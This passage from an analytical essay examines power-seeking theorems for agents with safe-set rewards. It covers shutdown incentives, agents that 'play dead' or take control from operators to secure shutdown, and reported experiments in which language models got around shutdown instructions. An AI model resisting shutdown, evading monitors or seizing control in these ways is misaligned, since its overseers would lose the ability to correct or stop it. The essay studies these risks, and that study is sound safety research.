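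For a safe-set reward, the strength of this argument depends on how long the system stays in K after shutdown. In the sealed store, the robot is indifferent between running and shutting down until it gets the request. If the request makes it even slightly more suspicious that it could damage the seal, it strictly prefers to shut down. In the winter room, switching off is worth only 1.99, so the controller would prefer to comply only if the request convinced it that running carries a hazard of about 50% per step. Ring and Orseau's survival agent would learn from the request mainly that someone might be about to delete it.

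Thorstad's argument also relies on catastrophes being much worse than ordinary failures, so that even a small chance of one matters. A safe-set reward can't represent this difference, because a room at 17 degrees and a burnt-down building both earn 0. A warning about fire therefore counts for no more than a warning about a permanent chill. An agent with this reward also cares about human preferences only if they are part of the constraint or affect its chances of staying in K.

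### When the designer hasn't specified a reward for being off

Many models of an agent end when the agent is switched off. Whether being off is good or bad for the agent then depends on the reward scale. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves this for agents like AIXI. It defines death as receiving no more observations or rewards, and shows that an agent maximising expected reward treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. If all other rewards are between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever some alternative has a positive value. If all other rewards are negative, it chooses certain death as soon as it can.

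Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't affect which policies are optimal. It does here because the reward for being off stays at 0. For a safe-set reward, the shift effectively moves the off state into or out of K. The table uses γ = 0.99, a 1% hazard and a running agent that is currently in K.

| Reward in K | Reward outside K | Total if it stays on | Total if it switches off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
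| 1 | 0 | 50.25 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | −49.75 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 1 |

An agent that earns 1 for being safe avoids shutdown, while an agent that loses 1 for being unsafe seeks it, even though the two rewards seem to express the same goal. On the third scale, being off is halfway between safe and unsafe, and the agent stays on only if the hazard is below about 0.99%. A designer has to include the off state in the model and give it a reward explicitly to avoid deciding by accident how it compares with being safe.

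Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI becomes more confident of its safety the longer it survives. Because it never observes its own death, its estimate of the risk along the path it takes goes to 0, even if the real risk does not. This could weaken an agent's reason to seek shutdown. If being off counts as safe and the agent comes to believe that its hazard is 0.01% instead of 1%, its estimated total for staying on rises from 50.25 to 99.02, close to the 100 for being off.

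### The drawbacks of making shutdown attractive

If being switched off counts as safe, the agent has no incentive to resist shutdown, but in a hazardous world it will switch itself off at the first opportunity. *Quantifying stability* describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful.

A task reward can keep the agent running, but it may need to be large. Suppose the agent earns an extra reward b for every step on which it is running and in K. Any positive b is enough if there is no hazard, but with a hazard h, b must exceed h/((1 − γ)(1 − h)). At γ = 0.99, this threshold is 0.10 for a hazard of 0.1%. For a hazard of 1% it is 1.01, so the task reward must be larger than the per-step reward for being in K.

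Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making use of this behaviour. They would give an AI the sole final goal of being shut down, put barriers in its way, and remove them once it had done useful work. If the AI became able to get past the barriers by itself, it would switch itself off. They also argue that such an agent has less reason than others to keep making sure it has succeeded, because it can't do anything once it is off.

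An agent that wants to be off can still have a reason to take control away from its operators first. Conitzer, who explores a similar proposal, warns that an AI might make major changes to the world to improve its chances of a successful shutdown, or create other powerful systems to make sure it had worked. A safe-set reward can create the same incentive if shutdown is reversible. Suppose that operators restart the agent with probability 10% at each step while it is off. After each restart, it must run for one step, with a 1% hazard, before it can switch off again. At γ = 0.99, being off is then worth 91.81, compared with 100 if shutdown were permanent. The agent would accept an immediate risk of up to about 9% to stop the operators from ever restarting it.

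## Do the theorems' assumptions hold for the safe sets people would specify?

A majority within an orbit predicts what a particular safe set will favour only if designers are about equally likely to specify any member of that orbit. But in practice, people define safe sets as ranges of quantities they care about, such as temperature or distance from an obstacle, and very few members of an orbit are ranges of any quantity.

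### Ranges and arbitrary collections of states

Suppose a heating controller's states are the whole degrees from 0 to 40, and its safe set is the five states from 18 to 22. The orbit contains every choice of five states from the 41, or 749,398 sets. Only 37 of these are ranges of consecutive degrees. The rest are collections like {3, 11, 12, 27, 40}, which nobody would specify as a safe set. If the thermometer reads half degrees, the same range has nine states out of 81, and the orbit grows to about 260 billion sets, of which 73 are ranges.

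Turner and colleagues accept that this matters. They write that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward to favour power wherever their conditions hold, but that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the theorems' approach designer neutrality. We want to know what will happen given designers' choices, and he thinks the theorems show at most that designers need to use some judgment. Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add that training shapes the goals an agent learns, so those goals aren't random draws either.

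Counting only natural constraints can reverse the result. For example, suppose a pump controls the water in a tank with six levels, 0 to 5. While it runs, the pump can hold the water at any level from 1 to 5, but its minimum flow is too high to keep the tank empty. If it switches itself off for good, the tank drains to 0 and stays there. The pump's controller maximises average reward, so only the level where the water settles matters.

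| Class of safe sets | Sets | Running strictly better | Off strictly better | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any collection of levels (at least one) | 63 | 31 | 1 | 31 |
| Any range, such as "2 to 4" | 21 | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| Lower limits, "at least 1" to "at least 5" | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper limits, "at most 0" to "at most 4" | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The top row combines six whole orbits, one for each size of safe set, and running never loses in any of them. But a designer worried about floods will write an upper limit, and running is never strictly better for upper limits. The permutation argument fails for these because swapping levels 0 and 3 turns "at most 0" into "exactly 3", which isn't an upper limit. A designer worried about drought will write a lower limit, and the controller then always has a strict reason to avoid shutdown.

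For ranges, the result also depends on where the water settles after shutdown. Suppose instead that a stream keeps the unattended tank at level 2, and that the running pump can hold the water at any other level. Level 2 is in the middle of the scale, so 12 of the 21 ranges include it, and running is strictly better for only the other 9. Across all collections, running is still strictly better for 31 of 63. Permutations don't depend on the order of the levels, so the resting level's position on the scale doesn't affect this count.

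The permutation argument can still work for a class much smaller than an orbit. Whenever a constraint in the class favours the smaller set of options, swapping labels has to produce another constraint in the class that favours the larger set. For example, suppose a repair will permanently cut the heat either to room A or to both B and C, and the controller chooses which. The constraint is a temperature range for one of the three rooms, which an unheated room can't meet. The controller cuts off A if the constraint is about B or C, and cuts off B and C if it is about A. Swapping the names of two rooms turns one natural constraint into another, so two thirds of these constraints lead the controller to keep two rooms heated rather than one.

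A constraint on a measured quantity also gives the same reward to every state with the same value of that quantity. Suppose a building settles at one temperature if its controller is off, and at any of three others if it is on. Each of those three is possible with 100 combinations of fan speed and lighting, so there are 301 states in total. If exactly one state is safe, leaving the controller on is better in 300 of the 301 possible cases. But if the constraint is only about temperature, and one of the four temperatures is safe, leaving it on is better in three cases out of four. A detailed model of the building therefore makes the tendency look much stronger than it is for constraints about temperature.

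### Other goals the agent might have had

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own values, so we can't directly infer what it will do from facts about permuted versions of those values. His example is an agent that switches itself off in Turner and colleagues' environment with the two rooms and the off state. It values the off state at 3, the two connected states in the left room at 2 each, the two in the right room at 1 each, and the other three states at 0.

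There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight values among the eight states. For an agent that maximises average reward, shutting down is strictly best in 321 of them, or about 19%. The 19% no longer matters once we know which arrangement the agent has.

Thorstad doubts the natural reply, that the agent was lucky because a slightly different design or training process could have given it one of the other arrangements. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a robber's values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him much more likely to be a criminal.

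This objection is convincing for safe sets up to a point. A designer who wants a room between 18 and 22 degrees won't specify {3, 11, 12, 27, 40} by accident. But designers do make small mistakes, and a small mistake can give the controller a reason to avoid shutdown. In the tank that drains to 0, the constraint "at most 4" makes the controller indifferent to shutdown. If an engineer writes "1 to 4" because the gauge has no mark for 0, the controller has a strict reason to stay on. To judge how likely an agent is to be harmless, we would need to know how often designers make errors like this, which an orbit doesn't measure.

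### Splitting up the off state

Thorstad also argues that the threat the theorems identify is not durable, because it may have an easy technical fix. Suppose we replace the off state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state there to any other in one step, but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorems imply that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. Each of these states could be harmless, such as counting sheep.

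Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive choices. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, engineers could remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike and treat them as a single off state, they give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the second response.

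We can see the effect on safe sets by splitting the off state into copies. Suppose an agent can end up in any of three running states or any of the off states, and we count every subset of these end states as a possible safe set.

| Off states | Possible safe sets | Running strictly better | Off strictly better | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 7 | 7 | 50 |
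| 5 | 256 | 7 | 31 | 218 |

With one off state, running is better for seven safe sets and shutting down is better for one. Replacing that off state with five copies raises the count for shutting down to 31, while the count for running stays at seven. The copies could differ in something as trivial as the colour of a standby light.

If the constraint is "the agent is running", however, splitting the off state changes nothing, because the constraint doesn't depend on the light. All the copies are outside the safe set, and running is strictly better in every row. The Dreamland objection is therefore strong against predictions based on counts, but it doesn't give designers a fix for an agent whose constraint rules out shutdown. Dreamland would attract such an agent only if one of its states satisfied the constraint, but then a single safe off state would already make the agent indifferent.

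### Irregular chance

When moves are random, the theorems often don't apply, because they require one set of futures to contain an exact copy of another. With random moves, a long-run pattern is a list of probabilities. Swapping labels only reorders the list, so patterns made up of different probabilities can't be copies of each other.

Suppose route A leads to one of two end states, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Route B lets the agent choose between two gambles, each with its own pair of end states and probabilities of 61% and 39%. Route B offers more choice, but Theorem 6.13 doesn't cover the comparison because swapping end states can't turn probabilities of 60% and 40% into 61% and 39%. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to meet, and they leave "almost similar" sets of futures to later work.

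The tendency can still exist when the condition fails, but we have to count the safe sets ourselves to find out. If one of the six end states is safe, B is strictly better for four of the six possible safe sets and A for two. If two are safe, B is better for ten sets and A for five.

Hazards cause a deeper problem. Suppose an agent must settle permanently at either an exposed site with a 1% chance of failure per step or a protected site with a 0.1% chance. The map has four states: the start, the two sites and the failed state. With γ = 0.99, an agent at the exposed site spends an expected discounted total of 50.25 steps there and 49.75 in the failed state. At the protected site, the figures are 90.99 and 9.01. No relabelling of the states makes these totals match, so we must calculate the value of each site for each safe set. The totals below start when the agent arrives at the site.

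| Safe states | Exposed site | Protected site | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start, exposed, protected | 50.25 | 90.99 | protected |
| Start, exposed, failed | 100 | 9.01 | exposed |
| Start, protected, failed | 49.75 | 100 | protected |
| Exposed, protected, failed | 100 | 100 | tie |
| Exposed only | 50.25 | 0 | exposed |
| Protected only | 0 | 90.99 | protected |
| Failed only | 49.75 | 9.01 | exposed |
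| Start only | 0 | 0 | tie |

Within an orbit, the protected site is better for twice as many reward functions as the exposed site when three states are safe, but for only half as many when one is. "Most" has to hold in every orbit, so neither site is better for most reward functions. But only the top row describes a constraint that anyone would write, and an agent with that constraint would accept a 45% risk of immediate failure to move from the exposed site to the protected one, as calculated earlier. The theorems are therefore hardest to apply where a safe-set reward can create the strongest incentive to seek power. In those cases, we have to calculate the agent's incentives directly from the hazards.

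### States the agent can't see

The theorems also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partially observable. They expect their main conclusions to hold in those tasks too, but they haven't proved it.

Under a safe-set reward, limited observation gives an agent another reason to gain power, which a fully observed model leaves out. Suppose an agent has to connect a generator to one of two sheds. One contains an endless supply of fuel. The other is empty, and connecting to it stops the generator for good. If the agent can see which shed has the fuel, it is in the viability kernel, and with γ = 0.9 its expected discounted reward is 10. If it has to guess, its expected discounted reward is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. If the generator had enough fuel for one more step, the agent would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate failure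 to look inside the sheds before choosing.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues more generally that acquiring free information never reduces what an agent can achieve, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. A model in which the agent already knows everything can't represent the incentive to acquire information.

The theorems' restriction to finitely many states matters less. A real temperature can take infinitely many values, so the orbit of a temperature range has infinitely many members. Dividing the scale into steps makes the orbit finite, but the count then depends on the size of the steps. Direct calculation avoids this problem. For example, the argument that all viable policies tie works for any number of states.

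### Power over other people

Even where the theorems apply, an agent that seeks POWER need not seek power over people. Thorstad calls this problem premise shifting. The argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity depends on the claim that many agents would pursue some goal far enough to disempower us, but Turner and colleagues' results are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad considers two ways to fill this gap and finds both incomplete.

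One argument is that an agent keeps its options open by taking resources from people, who might otherwise use them to limit what it can do. Thorstad replies that getting rid of people could also close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. And an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. The other argument is that POWER is itself the dangerous kind of power. But POWER measures how well an agent can achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

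Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what follows if we know nothing about an agent's desires and treat them as random. He finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving the agent's current desires, and towards having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. Having more choices isn't the same as having power in the ordinary sense. More choices also take longer to consider, and having more than others can cause resentment.

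Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have only small downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't assume the downsides are small without assuming something about the agent's desires.

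This answer is weaker for a safe-set reward, because we know that the agent's only desire is to stay in K. Thorstad's argument is weaker for the same reason. He points out that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with only a safe-set reward has no other values to restrain it. If its designers add one, they change the reward, and the agent's behaviour will depend on what they added.

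A safe-set reward restrains an agent by making it easy to satisfy. Tarsney gives an example in which power is not rivalrous at all. A group of friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested. Each can get any pizza they like, so all of them have complete power over the order at once. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

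A range conflicts with fewer of an occupant's choices than a single target does. A controller constrained to keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees has no conflict with an occupant who sets it to 21, but would have one if the occupant chose 24. If the controller predicts that the occupant might later do this, it has a reason to lock the thermostat now, even though the current setting is within the range.

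### How hard is it to specify a harmless constraint?

Turner and colleagues reply that even designers trying to specify a good reward may find it hard to avoid one that encourages harmful power-seeking. They don't prove this, and Thorstad insists that it needs its own argument. For safe sets, the earlier cases with an off switch provide part of that argument. Once there is a hazard, the designer can't get an agent that both does useful work and accepts shutdown by either including the off state in K or leaving it out, and so has to add something beyond the constraint.

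Tarsney defends the idea of instrumental convergence in a more general setting than Turner and colleagues'. An agent makes a finite series of choices that lead to final outcomes, and its utilities for these outcomes are random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utilities in advance, and give zero probability to valuing every outcome equally. Any other details are left open. If two options tie, the agent picks one at random. Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for a kind of power, according to how often such an agent picks the option with more of it:

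- weak, if it is at least as likely to pick that option as the other;
- strict, if it is more likely to pick it;
- absolute, if it picks it with probability 1.

He measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Convergence is strict if one option offers every lottery that another does and at least one more. It is absolute if the first option extends the other's lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other.

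He also proves, using utilities of 0 and 1 as a safe-set reward does, that no ranking of all situations by power can predict these choices. Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes, and the agent can either rule out any one of them or make any one three times as likely as each of the others. If nine outcomes are safe, ruling out the bad one gives a 100% chance of safety and boosting a good one gives 92%. If only one is safe, the figures are 11% and 25%. The two powers are equally useful when six outcomes are safe. An agent therefore prefers to block a few bad outcomes if its safe set is broad and to bring about a few good ones if it is narrow, so we can't rank the two powers without knowing how broad the safe set is.

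Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of getting absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. He expects convergence to predict less in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have close to random goals, but he remarks that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

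Tarsney makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good. An agent in its viability kernel is the extreme case, because it can already guarantee staying in K, so absolute power would add nothing to its reward. Tarsney's absolute result doesn't apply to such an agent either, since that result requires that the agent can't yet make any set of outcomes certain. A hazard can remove this certainty and make absolute power strictly better, though only slightly for an agent that is already well protected, like the one with three depots.

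## Would a trained agent behave like the optimal one?

A trained agent may differ from an optimal one because training rewards it only for the states it visits, and only for a limited time. CartPole, a standard test task for reinforcement learning, is a small example. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. According to the task's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step. An episode ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

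This is a safe-set reward, except that the agent also earns 1 for the step on which it fails, so an agent whose pole falls on the 500th step still earns the maximum of 500. Many other policies also earn the maximum, such as holding the cart still, rocking it from side to side or balancing the pole near one end of the track. The agent can even let the cart drift right by 0.004 units per step, because the cart has moved only 2 units when the episode stops and wouldn't cross the limit until about step 600. An optimal agent with an endless future would never drift like this, but the training reward doesn't penalise it.

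Another version of Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* gives a reward of 0 per step and −1 for failing. Without discounting, the agent gets the same return for failing at step 10 as at step 499, so it maximises its chance of lasting 500 steps rather than the number of steps it lasts.

Training breaks some ties. Many algorithms try random actions while they learn, so a policy that keeps the cart close to the edge fails more often than one that keeps it in the middle, and earns less during training. Once the agent almost always lasts 500 steps, though, the reward gives very little further guidance.

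### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár ask what an agent will do in states it never visited in training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's behaviour is optimal in the states it visited. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with that training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

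Krakovna and Kramár then consider an agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that rewards are never negative and that the off state gives its reward only once. Suppose the agent can also reach a recurrent state, meaning one that some policy is certain to return to. Let V be the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted. Their argument covers the case where V is above 1.

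- Shutting down earns the off state's reward once, while the other policy earns the recurrent state's reward V times. Shutdown can be strictly better only if the off state has the higher reward.
- If we swap the two rewards, the agent can earn the higher reward V times by carrying on, or the lower one once by shutting down. Shutdown is no longer optimal.
- The swap changes rewards only in states the agent never visited, so the new goal fits the training as well as the old one did.

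V depends on the discount factor γ. If the agent needs four steps to reach a state where it can stay, V is γ³/(1 − γ). This is 7.29 at γ = 0.9 but 0.25 at γ = 0.5, and it exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.68.

With n suitable recurrent states there are n different swaps, so by the n-fold version of the counting argument, at least n goals favour carrying on for every goal that favours shutdown. Krakovna and Kramár conclude that n/(n + 1) of training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine recurrent states. As in the earlier theorems, the count leaves out ties.

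To turn this share into a probability, they assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks the goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume a high discount factor, finitely many states and actions, and a new situation from which the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. They call these simplifying assumptions and hope that later work will relax them. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calls the result "analytic, not experimental".

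### What training leaves open about K

Suppose a robot has learned correctly which of the states it visited are in K, but training hasn't settled which unvisited states are in K. In a new building with no hazards, the robot can settle permanently in one of three unfamiliar rooms or switch itself off. Its learned K may include or exclude each of these four states, which gives 16 possible safe sets. The table shows how many of these sets favour each choice. The counts depend on how often the off state gives reward when it is in K, and on whether the robot can still get back to a room it knows to be safe.

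| Off state pays | Known safe room | Running strictly better | Off strictly better | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once | no | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Every step | no | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Once | yes | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Every step | yes | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The top row matches Krakovna and Kramár's setting. If exactly one of the four states is safe, three of the four possible safe sets favour running and one favours shutdown. This three-to-one ratio is the smallest their theorem allows.

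The bottom row drops their assumption that the robot can't return to a familiar state, and uses an off state that gives reward at every step, as in the earlier sections. The robot then strictly avoids shutdown exactly when its learned K excludes the off state. Otherwise, running and shutting down are equally good. The two cases are evenly split, and adding more unfamiliar rooms doesn't change that.

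If the off state gives a reward only once, the robot avoids shutdown even when it has learned that being off is safe. With γ = 0.9, switching off is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while returning to the known room is worth 10. CartPole episodes end similarly, with one last reward and then nothing. A designer who includes the off state in K but ends the episode there still gives the agent a reason to stay on.

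We can't tell from the robot's behaviour in training whether its learned K includes the off state. Suppose it passed its off switch a thousand times without using it. With a safe-set reward, it was already earning the maximum by staying in K, so passing the switch was optimal whether or not K included the off state. If the robot had some other goal, passing the switch might show that it valued being off less than what it was doing.

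Thorstad rejects the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with the training rewards. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away, but adding more bad options hardly makes walking away less likely. People learn general lessons about theft. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn features that carry over to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

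This is a good reason not to assume that the off state is equally likely to be inside or outside K, but it doesn't show which way an agent will generalise. A heating controller that learned "the room is in range" would count being off in mild weather as safe. One that learned "the display shows 18 to 22" would count it as unsafe, because the display goes blank. If the display was lit throughout training, both constraints fit the training equally well, just as both goals did in CoinRun. The designers would need to include examples of safe shutdown to distinguish the two constraints. Thorstad is sympathetic to a related proposal to give agents ample experience of shutdown requests in training.

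### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument from optimal agents to learning algorithms. Their main example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple and collects items. They examine which action an agent takes first and whether it leaves the first room. They prove only some of their claims.

| How the agent chooses | Claim | Support |
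| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the first action with the highest reward | Rewards favour actions other than "down" by at least 4 to 1 | proof |
| Learns by trial and error which first action pays most | The same ratio | heuristic argument, then proof |
| Plans for the best-paid screen at step 1,000 | Most rewards lead it out of the first room | semi-formal argument, then proof |
| Trains with DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm | No item rewards lead it out of the room | explanation based on DQN's weak exploration |
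| Trains with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms | Swapping the rewards for a key and a sword can lead it out | informal argument |
| Trains with Go-Explore, an algorithm built for exploration | Rewards can redirect it even more easily | conjecture |

The result for the planning agent comes from counting possible screens. Far more of them are outside the first room than inside it, so the screen with the highest reward is usually outside.

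The agent trained by the algorithm that can explore three more rooms gets a reward at the end for each item it holds. The first room has a key, and one of the others has a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if training produces an agent that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two rewards then produces an agent that leaves. DQN can't respond to this swap because it never finds the sword.

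They infer that better algorithms will usually be more retargetable, because these algorithms can find and learn more outcomes. They also expect sufficiently advanced training to produce agents that seek power in the real world, but present important steps in this argument as speculation.

Turner and Tadepalli give an example of a safe-set reward with a single safe state. The agent earns 1 in the game's initial state and 0 everywhere else, and any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If we swap the rewards of the initial and final states, the optimal policy is to finish the game, which they say most algorithms at the time couldn't learn. Both rewards belong to the same orbit. A weak algorithm may therefore produce far fewer power-seeking agents than we would expect from counting optimal policies, and this gap should shrink as algorithms improve.

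The argument about the key and the sword requires different rewards for different items. Turner and Tadepalli remark that under a constant reward, the algorithm's inductive bias would produce agents that don't leave the first room. Inductive bias is an algorithm's tendency to favour some policies over others that fit the training equally well. A safe-set reward is constant for an agent that never leaves K, so inductive bias can matter a great deal. Turner and Tadepalli don't prove that this bias favours staying put, and other algorithms may have a different bias. An entropy bonus, for example, favours states with many viable actions.

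### Reward as a cause of behaviour

All these arguments assume that the agent pursues a reward function, whether the designer's or one it learned. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that deep reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that primarily value their reward. In Turner's view, a reward for picking up rubbish strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognising rubbish, looking for it and putting it away, rather than informing the agent how good a tidy room is. As Turner and Tadepalli note, strengthening these computations doesn't ensure that the agent will pursue reward in situations unlike its training.

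If Turner is right, we can't infer that a trained agent will avoid shutdown just because doing so is optimal for its reward. A CartPole network, for example, may have learned only to push the cart towards the side where the pole is leaning, and may have no preference about being switched off.

But the reassuring results about safe-set rewards depend on the same assumption. We showed that an optimal agent with one working depot gains nothing from a second if there are no hazards. But if refilling always came before another long run of reward in training, the agent might have learned a general tendency to collect fuel, and it might go on collecting long after it had enough to stay in K. Limiting the reward to 1 per step doesn't guarantee that the agent's learned goals have a similar limit.

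Turner's argument is compatible with a weaker version of the theorems. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that highly capable agents may pursue goals of their own, and that different rewards in training would produce different goals. If so, the training process might still be retargetable, even though the agent doesn't value the reward itself. We would then need to know which goals a safe-set reward tends to produce, which we can't learn from the orbit of that reward.

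### Small changes of setting

An agent that accepts shutdown in testing may not do so after deployment. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna examine when an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will still do so in a slightly different one. Their "safe states" are shutdown states that the agent can't leave, not the states in K.

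The first theorem concerns agents that are close to optimal for a known reward. The distance between two settings depends on how close their states are. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and if the same actions lead from them to similar states. Suppose that every policy within ε of the optimal value shuts down within N steps on average. After a small enough change to the setting, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down within N + 1 steps, as long as no other state closely resembles shutdown.

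Gunter and colleagues show what can go wrong without that last condition. They add a state that is almost the same as being off, except that it gives the agent a tiny reward and a tiny chance of escaping at each step. Actions that used to lead to shutdown now lead to this new state instead. However small the change, nearly optimal agents never shut down. They stay in the new state for a long time and then become active again, which Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead".

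When running and shutting down are equally good under a safe-set reward, the theorem offers no guarantee, because some optimal policies never shut down. It can apply only if shutting down is strictly better than running. Even then, a standby mode that is in K and free of hazards would be as good as being off, and the agent could wake up from it.

Their second theorem concerns a fixed policy, such as a language model whose inputs change slightly between testing and deployment. It limits how much the probability of eventual shutdown can fall. For a simple agent with one off state and a probability q of shutting down at each step, the limit is (1/q)(1 + 1/q) times the size of the change, provided the change is small enough. The size combines changes in the model's inputs and in the transition probabilities. For a change of 0.0001, the probability of shutdown can fall by at most 1.1 percentage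 points if q is 10%. If q is 1%, the limit is above 100 percentage points, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to be useful in practice. An agent that eventually shuts down may also resist for a while before it does. As language models become more capable, they may distinguish testing from deployment more sharply, which would increase the distance between the two settings by this measure.

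### Experiments on survival

To test the theorems on safe-set rewards, researchers could train agents on many reward functions from the same orbit, offer each agent a way to shut down in a new situation, and count how many avoid shutting down. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do this. Several recent studies examine survival and shutdown, but they measure something else.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed language models in a simulated world where they needed energy to live. All the models showed survival behaviour, although nobody had given them survival as a goal. The study attributes this to the human writing in their training data, so the result isn't evidence about survival rewards.

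Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. These models had a task to finish, so the experiment doesn't isolate a goal of staying in K either.

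Despite its title, *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that were trained to acquire resources. The models wrote code to free up storage space on a simulated computer network, and the researchers trained them further only on attempts that gained space. In one series, the average space taken over per run rose from about 3,700 to 17,000 megabytes after one round of training. A safe-set reward would have stopped rising once the model had enough space to survive.

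Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, rewarded agents directly for a kind of power called empowerment, which is how much control an agent has over its future. In one test, the agents played Crafter, a game about gathering resources, making tools and fighting enemies, and the reward counted only their control over the items they carried. Early in training, they learned to make and use tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

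These results suggest that agents trained to gain control can also learn to protect themselves, but they don't show whether agents trained only to survive would learn to gain control.
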